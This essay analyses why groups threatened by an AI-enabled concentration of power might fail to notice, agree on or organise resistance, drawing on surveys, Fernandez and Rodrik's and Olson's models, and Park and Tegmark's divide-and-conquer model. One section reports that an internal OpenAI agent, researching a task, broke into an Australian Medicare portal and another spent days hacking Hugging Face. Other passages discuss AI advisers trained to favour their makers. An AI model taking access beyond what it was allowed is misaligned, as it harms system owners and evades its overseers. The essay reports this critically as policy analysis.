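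Most members of this group worked in or studied AI, usually with no more than five years' experience, and had found the survey through a newsletter or social media. They are not the legislators, generals or union leaders who, in the optimistic argument, would have to block a shift in power. At the end of 2025, fewer than one in a hundred Americans thought technology was the country's biggest problem. The information was available, but few of the people who stood to lose power were giving it much attention.

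People who agreed about what AI can do would still disagree about what follows. To find where experts disagree most, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters what different possible results of tests on automated AI research would mean for society. Some people think such automation would transform the economy, and others doubt it. A government that learned of a breakthrough early could therefore still receive contradictory advice about whether it threatened anyone.

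### A breach in Australia

On 19 June 2026, an AI *agent*, a system that takes actions by itself to complete a task, was researching medical spending for OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in September that the agent had opened both public and non-public files, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). The data were not sensitive, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

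Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports the timeline from papers that a minister later tabled in parliament. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review that covered billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed an address that takes security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, found the email the next day during a routine check. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived, which was 92 days after the breach. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI noticed the breach, at least 29 more passed before it told the Australian government, and the last nine passed inside the government.

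OpenAI attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The first delay is harder to fix with a reporting rule, because a company can't report what it doesn't know. Something similar happened in July, when an OpenAI agent spent days breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI noticed only well after others had contained the attack and alerted the FBI, according to unnamed sources in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. The Australian government was no quicker to notice the breach of its health portal. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Albanese as saying the investigation would also examine why official systems had missed it.

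The breach gave OpenAI some health statistics and file names but no influence over anyone, so it was not even a small shift in power. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI also reported the breach itself, so the delays show how slowly news can travel when a company has decided to disclose something. A company that wanted to hide a growing hold over a government would not send the email at all. Still, the Australian reaction mildly supports the optimistic argument, because a minor intrusion was enough for the prime minister to complain directly to OpenAI's chief executive and for his government to set up a taskforce.

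By November the Australian government had accepted 18 recommendations, including one to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". It released the recommendations but not the review behind them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), so the public still could not read what had gone wrong. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports plans for a dedicated regulator with significant penalties, and the government intends to legislate in 2027.

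That is fast for a legislature, but even a law passed on the first day of 2027 would come more than six months after the breach. If AI progress became ten times faster, six months would bring as much change as five years do now, and a four-year term of office would cover forty years' worth. Courts would have the same difficulty, since they need a dispute, evidence and often an appeal before they settle anything. Those who stand to lose power would be more likely to notice a sudden change than a slow one, but they might still have no time to respond.

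### What companies disclose, and to whom

AI companies have been more open than some forecasters expected. Several people in the 2025 survey expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on cybersecurity tasks because these would attract scrutiny. But the companies published them, which is one reason the forecast was too low. OpenAI also raised its public risk ratings for its models in three areas during 2025. One was autonomy, which includes models' ability to improve themselves, so outsiders got some warning about the automation of AI research.

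Voluntary disclosure is weak because the company decides what to report. The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating for persuasion, but nobody could score the answers because OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework that April. This category matters especially to threatened actors, since a persuasive model could help its owner talk them out of resisting.

Laws can make some disclosure compulsory. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their methods for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model they release. Developers must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use only internally. Those summaries are exempt from public-records requests, so voters do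 not see them. New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety information and to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to notify the European Commission and to report serious incidents to its AI Office. They must also give regulators detailed technical documents on request and publish a summary of the training data. These duties mainly apply to models placed on the European market, so they may not cover a model that its developer uses only internally.

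All three laws mainly reveal capabilities and accidents. California's, for instance, defines a catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries and property damage from causes such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. That definition would not cover a chief executive who was quietly becoming indispensable to a government. The laws also inform only some of the people at risk. The Australian government does not see a report filed in California or the EU unless someone passes it on, and a rival state worried about a hidden military build-up would learn even less.

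### Ordinary steps and biased advisers

Control is harder to see than capability partly because it can build up through normal transactions. Suppose a ministry buys software from a company, then hires the company to analyse data, then stops replacing its own analysts when they leave. If it loses 10% of them a year, each cut looks like a modest saving, but after ten years only about 35% remain, and the ministry may no longer be able to check the company's work or manage without it.

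An observer who raised the alarm at every such step would nearly always be wrong. Suppose one in a hundred contractors is on its way to controlling the agency it serves. All the dangerous ones show some warning sign, such as supplying both the data and the advice, but so do 10% of the harmless ones. Only about 9% of the contractors with the sign are then dangerous. Officials who ignored the sign would usually be right, but ignoring it in a dangerous contractor would be disastrous.

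Hadshar described a political version to Qureshi in the 80,000 Hours interview. Small groups inside political parties already choose who can stand for election. If they handed more of this work to AI systems that favoured the technology companies, voters would increasingly choose among candidates who approved of those companies, without anyone having cancelled an election or broken a law. She also mentioned that AI could replace the government employees who might object. Unless someone designs a way for AI systems to report wrongdoing, replacing those employees would remove a source of warnings.

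People might turn to AI to understand what is happening, and its advice might be slanted. A company could deliberately train its model to favour the company, or could do so by accident if nobody thought about how the training might tilt the model's advice. Qureshi asked why people wouldn't distrust whatever an AI told them about its powerful makers. Hadshar replied that people could have dismissed everything on the internet too, but instead formed habits about which parts to believe. She also expects events and information to come so fast that nobody can keep up without AI to filter them. She worries less about slanted advice to the general public than to journalists and the US Supreme Court, because those two are more important checks on power.

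She conceded that if AI advice became bad enough, people might stop using it, which would prevent some of the worst outcomes. Moderate bias could therefore be more dangerous than severe bias. An adviser that is reliable on tax, medicine and engineering, and biased only when its maker's interests are at stake, would pass almost any routine check.

Asking a second model from a rival company is an obvious safeguard, but it works only if the two companies want different things, because their models' answers will then differ and the user will know to look further. When the companies want the same thing, as Apex and Paradox do over their merger, the user hears the same argument twice and may mistake the agreement for independent confirmation. A legislature would need at least one AI adviser whose maker had nothing to gain from the decision.

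This is still mostly argument. Hadshar acknowledges in her profile that people's defences against manipulation may already be quite good, and that AI may not prove much better at it than humans are. She favours building AI tools that help people understand events and coordinate, but she told Qureshi that such tools would also help anyone planning a coup. Her profile also includes a warning that people who believe everyone else is gathering power may try to seize it first, so a threatened actor who sees the shift coming could try to take power itself.

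## Uncertainty about who will lose and how dangerous AI is

In the early 1960s the governments of Taiwan and South Korea opened their economies to foreign trade against the wishes of local business. Chile's government did the same in the 1970s and Turkey's in the 1980s. All four were authoritarian, and in each country business later became the strongest defender of the policy it had opposed. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) attributes this change of mind to uncertainty. Before the reforms, few owners could tell whether their own firms would gain or lose.

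Threatened actors face the same difficulty with AI. If they can't tell that they will lose, the second premise of the optimistic argument fails.

### How a majority can reject what would benefit it

Suppose 100 people vote on a reform. Forty of them know that they will gain 1 each. Of the other 60, 20 will gain 1 and 40 will lose 1, but none of the 60 knows which group they belong to. Each of them expects

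$$\tfrac{20}{60}(1) + \tfrac{40}{60}(-1) = -\tfrac13.$$

All 60 vote no, so the reform fails 60 to 40. Yet 60 of the 100 voters would have gained from it, and the group as a whole would have been better off by 20.

Fernandez and Rodrik's voters reject the reform even though they don't mind risk and know how many people will win and lose, and that a majority would be glad of the reform afterwards. This result requires that the number of people on each side matters more than how strongly they feel, as it does in a vote. If the winners could lobby at no cost and in proportion to their gains, the reform would pass. The winners could also promise to compensate the losers, but this runs into a commitment problem, because the majority that gained could later vote to stop paying.

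### How the same uncertainty can suppress opposition

The opposite can happen when a few people stand to gain a great deal. Suppose a new AI system will bring 10 firms out of 100 a gain of 100 each and cost the other 90 firms 8 each. If no firm knows which group it is in, each expects

$$0.1 \times 100 - 0.9 \times 8 = 2.8.$$

None of the firms resists, although 90 will lose. If they had known who would lose, those 90 would have had a reason to block the system. An AI-enabled power shift probably resembles this case more than the first one, since few win and those who do gain a great deal.

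Fernandez and Rodrik describe a similar case, but they expect mistaken acceptance of a reform to be shorter-lived than mistaken refusal. Voters who accept a bad reform find out how it affects them and can repeal it, while those who reject a good one learn nothing new and keep rejecting it. Over time this favours the status quo. A later comment on their paper, also called *Resistance to Reform* (2004), argues that a reform may survive more easily than this because it encourages people to move into the activities that benefit. Those people then vote to keep it, even if they would have rejected it had they known their fates at the start.

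Both arguments hold only if there is a second vote. The 90 firms find out that they are losers only after they have lost, and by then the winners may control the computing power, customers and political access that the losers would need to fight back. A mistaken decision to accept AI could then be permanent. Indecision also has different effects in the two cases, because a tariff stays in place until a government removes it, whereas AI development continues until somebody stops it.

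### Overconfidence and risk aversion

The firms in the example judged their chances accurately. Suppose now that each loser will lose 20. Every firm's true expectation is then a loss of 8, so all 100 should resist. But if each firm believes it has a 20% chance of winning, when only ten of the 100 can win, it expects to gain 4, and again none resists.

Polling on AI shows some sign of this optimism in people's views of their own lives. YouGov (2026) polled 1,099 American adults between 31 March and 2 April. Of these, 46% expected AI to have negative effects on society, but only 28% expected negative effects on their own lives. In both cases, 31% expected positive effects. The poll also found that 64% thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in the United States. Among people with jobs, 41% expected fewer in their own industry, and 36% were concerned about losing their own job or having their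 hours or pay cut.

Many more people expect AI to harm the country than expect it to harm them, which leaves fewer with a personal reason to resist. These answers don't prove that anyone is overconfident, because the number of jobs can fall while most people keep theirs, and someone may be unconcerned because they are close to retirement.

Risk aversion works the other way. The original gamble offers a 10% chance of gaining 100 and a 90% chance of losing 8. Suppose a firm values its money by the square root of the amount, so that each extra unit matters less than the one before. A firm that owns 10 values its present position at $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$ and the gamble at only $0.1\sqrt{110} + 0.9\sqrt{2} \approx 2.32$, so it resists. A firm that owns 1,000 would accept the same gamble, because a loss of 8 hardly affects it. Small firms would therefore object, while large firms, which have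 more means to block the technology, would accept it.

Fernandez and Rodrik note that a larger reform creates more uncertainty, which may strengthen risk-averse people's preference for the status quo. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, however, the ruler becomes less likely to block a technology as the gain from it grows.

### Three beliefs about AI and three policies

People disagree about what AI will do, although the discussion so far has assumed that they agree, and they act on their beliefs. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives the example of a bank run, in which customers who wrongly think a bank is failing withdraw their money and cause it to fail. He criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for describing societies that lose power without much resistance, and argues that the expectation of advanced AI could be enough to cause serious conflict. If he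 is right, resistance could begin before AI has done much damage. But people who expect to gain a lot from AI will also act on their expectations.

Someone who expects AI to be powerful and obedient will want to own it. Someone who expects it to escape human control will want to stop anyone from building it. Someone who expects a useful but ordinary technology will prefer to wait, because a ban or a crash programme would waste money. The table gives invented scores for how well each policy would turn out for a government.

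| Policy | AI is powerful and controllable | AI is powerful and uncontrollable | AI is modest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build it first | 50 | −100 | −20 |
| Join a stop that everyone keeps | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Wait while others build | −50 | −100 | 0 |

Three governments that accept all these scores, and are equally greedy and equally careful, can still choose differently because they disagree about the odds. The first puts the chances of the three outcomes, from left to right, at 60%, 10% and 30%. Its expected score is 14 for building, −10 for stopping and −40 for waiting, so it builds. The second puts the chances at 30%, 30% and 40%. For it, building scores −23 and waiting −45, so it wants a stop. The third is 90% sure that AI will be modest and gives the other outcomes 5% each. Waiting has an expected score of −7.5, so it waits.

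A stop works only if every government joins. It looks like the obvious compromise because the government that wants to build and the one that wants to wait both rank it second, but the first can do better by going ahead alone. Once it has started, the other two can no longer choose a stop. They would have to change its mind or make building more expensive, and they disagree about whether the danger justifies the effort. A stop is worth even less if some country might secretly break it, because those that kept to it could end up in the same position as if they had waited.

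People who agree that AI is dangerous can also want opposite things. As 80,000 Hours points out, a single developer would have no competitors pushing it to neglect safety, and it would be easier to keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists. Someone who mainly fears uncontrollable AI might therefore accept a monopoly, which someone worried about concentrated power wants to prevent. They could more easily agree on auditing models for hidden goals, which helps reveal whether a model has aims of its own or has been trained to secretly serve someone.

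### The case for waiting, and when it fails

Waiting is often sensible. A government that restricts a technology today pays for the restriction even if the danger turns out to be imaginary, while a government that waits can act only if it needs to. Call the chance that AI is dangerous $p$, the cost of acting $K$ and the loss if nobody acts $L$. Let $w$ be the chance that it will still be possible to act when clear evidence arrives. Acting now costs $K$, and the expected cost of waiting is

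$$p\,[\,wK + (1-w)L\,].$$

Suppose $p$ is 20%, $K$ is 10 and $L$ is 100. If the government can certainly act later, the expected loss from waiting is 2, compared with 10 from acting now. If there is an even chance that it will be too late, the expected loss from waiting rises to 11, and acting now is better. The two options are equal when the government has a 56% chance of still being able to act later. If $p$ is 50%, that threshold rises to 89%. Waiting is therefore the worse choice when the opportunity to act is likely to close before the evidence arrives, and the more probable the danger, the surer a government has to be that it will still be able to act.

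The chance to stop a loss of power to AI could disappear permanently. Past dictators died, and foreign enemies threatened their regimes. The 80,000 Hours profile suggests that a government run by AI could preserve a leader's values indefinitely, and that a single dominant world power would have no foreign enemies left.

The evidence may also come late or not at all. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. In the foreword, retired general Jack Shanahan and the institute's head, Philip Reiner, write that the national security community cannot agree on whether a loss of control would be visible before it mattered. Some forecasters are more hopeful and expect smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before a very large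 one. That may be true of accidents, but a shift in power might involve no deaths or damage, so it could happen without such a warning.

A government can spend a little now to keep open the option of acting later, for instance by training inspectors, testing models itself and keeping enough staff to work without the models. In the example with a 50% chance of being too late, suppose that spending 2 raises $w$ to 90%. The total expected cost falls to 5.8, which is lower than the cost of either acting now or waiting without this spending. Shanahan and Reiner recommend building this kind of testing capacity inside and outside government. However, a complete halt to AI development would also cut off some of the evidence, much as Fernandez and Rodrik's voters learn nothing from a reform they have rejected.

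### What experts, officials and the public believe

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 show wide disagreement, partly because of the questions they asked. AI Impacts, a research group, surveys researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals about the future of the field. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the latest results, which AI Impacts collected in December 2024 and published in September 2026. About 10% of those invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented.

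Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* covers a newspaper's survey of 50 Nordic researchers and experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed experts, superforecasters and members of the public in May and June 2026.

| Respondents | What they had to estimate | Answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | Portfolio |
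| Nordic researchers and experts | Risk that advanced AI causes extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, before 2050 | From low to 60–80%; some said nobody can estimate it | Omni |
| AI experts | Chance that an AI-related catastrophe kills more than 10% of people within five years, at some time before 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid | Forecasting Research Institute |
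| AI experts, superforecasters and the public | Chance that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050 | Medians 62%, 70% and 35% | Forecasting Research Institute |

AI Impacts found a median of only 5% in 2023, so concern among researchers was rising. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised how that earlier round framed the question. The question also combines extinction and disempowerment, so we can't tell from the answers which of the two a worried researcher had in mind.

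Forecasts of when AI could do all human work differ by decades depending on how the question is worded. AI Impacts asked when there would be an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the answer was 2042. When it asked about AI being able to automate every occupation, the answer was 2098. Nobody knows exactly why the gap is so large.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives 2050 as the experts' median date for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives before 2100. Their definition required a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The summary of the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* gives 2032 as the national security practitioners'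 best guess for a concept with the same name. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% of the 103 AI researchers polled by the news site Cybernews in October 2026 said it already existed.

The public expects much less change. In the YouGov poll, 12% thought AI was already better than professionals at writing legislation, and 17% thought it would be in ten years. For running a business the figures were 12% and 14%, and for judging court cases 10% and 13%. Most people who expect so little change would see little reason for legislators, managers or judges to worry about losing their positions.

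Experts think a major accident is more likely than the public does, but they also expect more good to come from AI. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected it to be positive, compared with 42.0% of the public. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,330 Americans about the next decade, and only 17% expected a positive effect.

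Large majorities of Americans favour regulation. In the Annenberg survey, 65% said the government had done too little, and AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 86% of likely voters want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Respondents gave up nothing by answering this way, and an off switch would not settle who controls it.

Officials are harder to survey. *What Washington Says About AGI* used AI models to find and score the public statements of every member of Congress. Few members had taken artificial general intelligence (AGI) seriously in public, and party made little difference. The method is rough, and politicians may take AGI more seriously than their statements suggest.

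The national security practitioners, who included former senior officials and retired officers, were far more worried. A third expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain it, and 40% saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing 10 million people. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, Tkeshelashvili describes respondents as "very confident" that AI will escape control in that time, which overstates a view held by a third of them. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, supported the survey.

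The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that a majority of these practitioners put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate to keep pursuing AI leadership. Shanahan and Reiner remark that this judgement has not been enough to make institutions act.

Few of these questions concern who will control AI. The Forecasting Research Institute came closest when it asked about democracy. If AI progress is rapid, its experts see roughly a 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 23.5% of experts put the centralisation of power among their top three concerns for the next five years. Picking three of the 24 risks at random would have given 12.5%, so many experts do worry about it,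 but most did not put it in their top three.

The Cybernews poll found researchers similarly divided. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 37.9% of them mainly feared malicious use, and 28.2% structural effects such as the concentration of power in a few companies. Nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most powerful models, 15.7% wanted to pause it and about a quarter wanted to keep the current pace. The online poll was small, but it suggests that people who share a technical background still disagree on policy.

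### Fear of losing control as a deterrent

Uncertainty about control might also hold back the people who want power. 80,000 Hours suggests that a would-be dictator may be less willing to use AI for a power grab if he suspects that it does not reliably pursue its user's goals, because it might act against him. In the table of policies, a government that is sure AI will be powerful prefers a stop over building it once it puts the chance of losing control above 40%. Some rising actors could therefore be willing to stop without anyone forcing them.

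But this deterrent has to work on everyone who could make the attempt. If ten people could, and each independently has an 80% chance of holding back, the chance that all ten hold back is about 11%. Whoever goes ahead is also likely to have underestimated the danger.

Fear of a rival can lead a government to build AI even when it also fears losing control of it. In the table, uncontrollable AI scores −100 whether a government builds it or waits while others do. If AI development can't be stopped, the danger of losing control gives that government no reason to hold back, and the prospect of a rival owning controllable AI gives it a strong reason to go ahead. The 80,000 Hours profile similarly warns that competition for so large a prize could make powerful actors more willing to make risky bets.

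The deterrent would also weaken as engineers learned to make AI more obedient. A company that solved this problem in private would know that it no longer had to fear its own systems, while its opponents might still be counting on that fear to restrain it.

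## Why people who share a threat fail to act together

Every firm in a competitive industry would like a higher price. But each gains by selling a little more, and the extra output lowers the price for all of them. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) showed that these firms have the same problem in politics. A tariff might help them all, but each does better if the others pay for the lobbying. This is true even if every firm is completely convinced that the tariff is in its interest.

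The third premise of the optimistic argument, that threatened actors will act together, can therefore fail even when they all foresee an AI-enabled power shift and know they will lose from it.

### Why small groups organise more easily

Olson's argument applies to any *public good*, which he defines as something a group cannot feasibly withhold from its other members once one member has it. Blocking usually fits this definition. For example, a law that stopped hospitals from replacing nurses with AI would protect nurses whether or not they had campaigned for it.

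Olson gives three reasons why large groups do worse than small ones. Each member gets a smaller share of the benefit. One member, or a handful, is also less likely to gain enough to justify providing the benefit for everybody. Finally, a large group is harder to organise, because somebody has to find the members and get them to agree on who contributes before anyone receives anything.

Suppose a campaign for a law to limit AI companies costs $100 million and raises the chance of passing the law by 10 percentage points. Without the law, five rival companies will lose $3 billion each, and ten million workers will lose $50,000 each. In total, the workers stand to lose $500 billion and the companies $15 billion. But the campaign is worth $300 million to each company, so any one of them would gain by paying for all of it. If the workers shared the cost equally, each would pay $10 for an expected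 gain of $5,000. Yet one worker's $10 raises the chance of success by only one in a hundred million, which is worth a twentieth of a cent to that worker.

Olson calls a group like these companies *privileged*, because at least one member has a reason to pay the whole cost. If the campaign cost $1 billion, no company would pay for it alone, but all five would gain by paying $200 million each. Each would notice if another failed to pay, so they might reach an agreement, though they might also quarrel over how to split the cost. The workers are a *latent* group. Nobody reacts if one worker contributes nothing, so no worker has a selfish reason to contribute.

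The campaign would collapse if every worker reasoned this way, but one worker's withdrawal doesn't cause the others to withdraw. Ideals can help, though Olson doubts that they are enough. He observes that no major state in modern history has supported itself on voluntary contributions, however patriotic its citizens. Still, people do vote, march and give money even when their own contribution makes almost no difference, so large groups are probably less passive than this calculation implies.

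Workers may also benefit from a campaign that someone else pays for. If a company would gain enough from a law to fund the campaign itself, it still has reason to do so when ten million workers would gain too. But the company will ask for the law that suits it, and that law might only require the leading AI company to share its models with competitors.

Olson says organisers need *selective incentives* to mobilise a latent group. These are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributes. Groups that formed for another purpose have an advantage because they have already done much of the work of organising. A union that exists to bargain over pay, for example, can add AI to its demands.

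So far, few people have organised against the most extreme outcomes. In its profile of the problem, 80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people working to reduce AI-enabled concentration of power. As of September 2025, the only public round of grants it knew of was worth $4 million. Olson's theory predicts such a small effort, but the effort would also be small if most people had never heard of the danger or didn't believe in it.

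### Park and Tegmark's model of a divided opposition

Threatened actors can also work hard and still lose because they fight separately. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) models a conflict between people who want to stop AI from replacing human workers and people who want to deploy it without such limits. The opposition has total strength $F$, which it divides equally among $m$ parts. The AI side has strength $sF$, which it divides among $n$ parts, so $s$ is the ratio of its strength to the opposition's.

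The two sides fight a series of battles, with one part of each side in each battle. The opposition's chance of winning a battle is its part's share of the strength present:

$$p = \frac{F/m}{F/m + sF/n} = \frac{1}{1+\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{sm}{n}.$$

Each victory moves the front by one place, and each defeat moves it back. The opposition wins the conflict once it has won $n$ more battles than it has lost. It loses once it has lost $m$ more than it has won. Mathematicians call this process *gambler's ruin*, because it also describes two gamblers who bet one coin at a time until one of them has no coins left. Its standard solution gives the opposition's chance of overall victory as

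$$q = \frac{1-\rho^m}{1-\rho^{m+n}}$$

when $\rho$ is not 1, and $m/(m+n)$ when it is. The table shows the results when the AI side is four times as strong and has two parts.

| Parts in the opposition ($m$) | $\rho$ | Chance of winning a battle | Chance of winning the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 33.3% | 14.3% |
| 2 | 4 | 20.0% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 6 | 14.3% | 2.8% |

A united opposition loses the conflict if it loses the first battle. If it wins that battle, which happens a third of the time, it either wins the next one and the conflict, or loses and returns to where it started. Its chance $q$ of winning the conflict therefore satisfies $q = \tfrac13(\tfrac13 + \tfrac23 q)$, which gives one in seven.

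Division does have one advantage, because an opposition with more parts can survive more defeats. If the AI side had only half the opposition's strength, an opposition split in two would win 80% of the time and a united one 76%. Park and Tegmark prove that once $s$ is large enough, unity is the best choice and the chance of victory falls towards zero as the opposition splits into more parts.

Division can also weaken the AI side. If the AI side is still four times as strong as a united opposition but is split into eight parts, the opposition wins about half the time. Park and Tegmark describe support for whistleblowers inside AI companies as an attempt to divide the AI side.

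The model has two extensions. One varies how much luck matters, from battles the stronger side always wins to battles either side is equally likely to win. The other gives an advantage either to the side defending its own territory or to the attacker.

### When a member will pay to unite

Suppose the opposition has two parts that could merge, at a cost of $c$ to each member. Victory would bring each member a benefit of $b$ in every future period. People usually value a benefit less the longer they wait for it, so the model multiplies a benefit $\ell$ periods away by $e^{-r\ell}$, where $r$ is the discount rate. Together, these benefits are then worth $b/(e^r - 1)$ today.

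With the numbers in the table, merging raises the chance of victory from 1/17 to 1/7, a gain of about 8.4 percentage points. A member gains by paying if

$$\frac{b}{e^r-1}\left(\frac17 - \frac1{17}\right) > c, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{b}{c} > \frac{e^r - 1}{0.084}.$$

The benefit per period must exceed about 1.25 times the cost at a discount rate of 0.1, and about 7.7 times the cost at a rate of 0.5. If each period is a year, a patient worker would pay $1,000 once for the chance of a victory worth more than about $1,250 a year, while an impatient one would need more than about $7,700 a year.

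One sentence in the paper says the opposite, that members refuse to unite when $r$ is sufficiently low. This appears to be a slip, because the inequality and the rest of the discussion imply that the impatient members refuse.

Park and Tegmark use the inequality to define five causes of disunity.

| Cause | What the member thinks | Effect on the inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Myopia | The future matters much less than the present | $r$ is high |
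| Naivety | Losing would not hurt me much compared with the cost of helping | The perceived $b/c$ is too low |
| Collaborationism | I will gain if the AI side wins | The perceived $b$ is negative |
| Defeatism | The AI side is too strong to stop | The perceived $s$ is too high |
| Complacency | The AI side is too weak to win | The perceived $s$ is too low |

A collaborationist would refuse to unite even if it cost nothing. A defeatist might badly want to win but think it impossible. If members believe the AI side is 40 times as strong as they are, for example, they expect unity to raise their chances of winning only from 0.06% to 0.24%. Even at the lower discount rate, the benefit would have to be about 60 times the cost to justify uniting. Complacent members who think the AI side is half as strong as they are would see unity as slightly harmful.

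Campaigners therefore have a narrow range to aim for, because members have to believe both that the threat is serious and that they could defeat it. In the two-part example, unity adds most, about 13 percentage points, when members think the AI side is roughly twice as strong as they are.

Defeatism can also be self-fulfilling. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar pointed out that a single battalion has sometimes taken over a country because the rest of the army believed the battalion had already won. She worries that someone could do the same with a small automated force and enough control over what people hear.

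The paper quotes AI industry figures whose words could encourage each of the five attitudes, but acknowledges that the quotations don't prove any intention to divide opponents. Some quotations fit their categories poorly. For example, the paper lists as defeatism a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that if everyone with a conscience refused to build AI, only people who ignored such scruples would build it. Amodei was discussing who should develop AI if somebody is going to, and his remark doesn't address whether a law could stop everyone.

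### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that members unite only if they all agree. This rules out free riding, because anyone who refuses to contribute prevents the merger and loses the whole 8.4-point gain along with everyone else. Suppose instead that 100 members could each supply a hundredth of the gain, and that those who contributed nothing would still benefit. At the lower discount rate, contributing would then be worthwhile for a member only if the benefit exceeded 125 times what they gave up. With a million members, it would have to exceed 1.25 million times that amount. The model may therefore suit an alliance of a few organisations, but it greatly understates the difficulty of uniting millions of individuals.

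Olson expected a unanimity rule to fail for another reason. If every member's agreement is essential, each can demand a bribe for it, and when many do, the group probably gets nothing. This problem doesn't arise in Park and Tegmark's model because its members cannot bargain. But disunity can also be stable in their model, because if two members refuse, neither can bring about the merger by changing only their own vote.

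The model also keeps the AI side's relative strength constant throughout the conflict, so an alliance formed in ten years is no weaker than one formed now. This leaves out a risk that Park and Tegmark raise elsewhere in the paper, that AI companies may make people dependent on their products before the public organises against them. Winning doesn't strengthen either side in the model, although a real union that won one dispute might find it easier to recruit for the next.

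Park and Tegmark cite three military campaigns and two corporate ones as historical support. In 1796 and 1797, Napoleon, with 38,000 troops, beat 52,000 Piedmontese and Austrians by separating them. In the First Balkan War, the Ottomans split up their field armies, which their enemies defeated one by one. In Egypt and Libya during the Second World War, 36,000 British troops routed 150,000 Italians whose positions were too far apart to help each other.

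In every case the divided side lost. A fair test would also include divided movements that won and united ones that failed. In two of the three military examples, the Ottoman and the Italian, a single state spread out its own forces, so neither is about allies who refused to unite. In the Balkans, a coalition of four countries won.

The corporate examples are more relevant. Packaging companies and their associates founded Keep America Beautiful, which ran campaigns against litter, and plastics companies created a council to promote recycling. Park and Tegmark argue that each campaign separated environmentalists who wanted to deal with existing waste from those who wanted companies to produce less of it. They make a reasonable case that the companies benefited from shifting attention to existing waste, but they don't show that a united movement would have beaten the companies.

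### Digital artists and Hollywood writers

The paper's main example from AI is digital artists in 2022 and 2023. According to Park and Tegmark, some artists saw the threat early, but others heard it was exaggerated and decided to wait. Within a year, image generators improved so much that many artists lost their income.

The paper compares pictures that the generator Midjourney made in July 2022 and July 2023, and the improvement is plain. The evidence about the artists is much weaker, since it consists of three social media posts. In one, a researcher announces a podcast episode about AI art. In another, an artist says that respected colleagues disagree about whether to oppose AI, but also doubts that opposition could change much, which is closer to defeatism than to complacency. In the third, an artist recalls having thought art almost impossible to automate. No survey shows how many artists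 waited or why, and there is no evidence that earlier action would have saved their work.

Some artists did act. The paper reports that Sarah Andersen and others brought a class action against three companies, including Midjourney. It also quotes an activist who struggled to find lawyers to help artists, and suggests that more lawyers would help if they realised that AI threatened their jobs too.

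Hollywood's writers, by contrast, struck for 146 days in 2023 and won contractual protection against AI. Park and Tegmark attribute this to the writers' urgency, and quote Justine Bateman, a union member and AI consultant, who warned during the strike that the unions would never have such leverage again. Another explanation, based on Olson's theory, is that the writers already had a union and a contract to negotiate, so they didn't have to build an organisation before they could resist.

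### Factions that fear each other more

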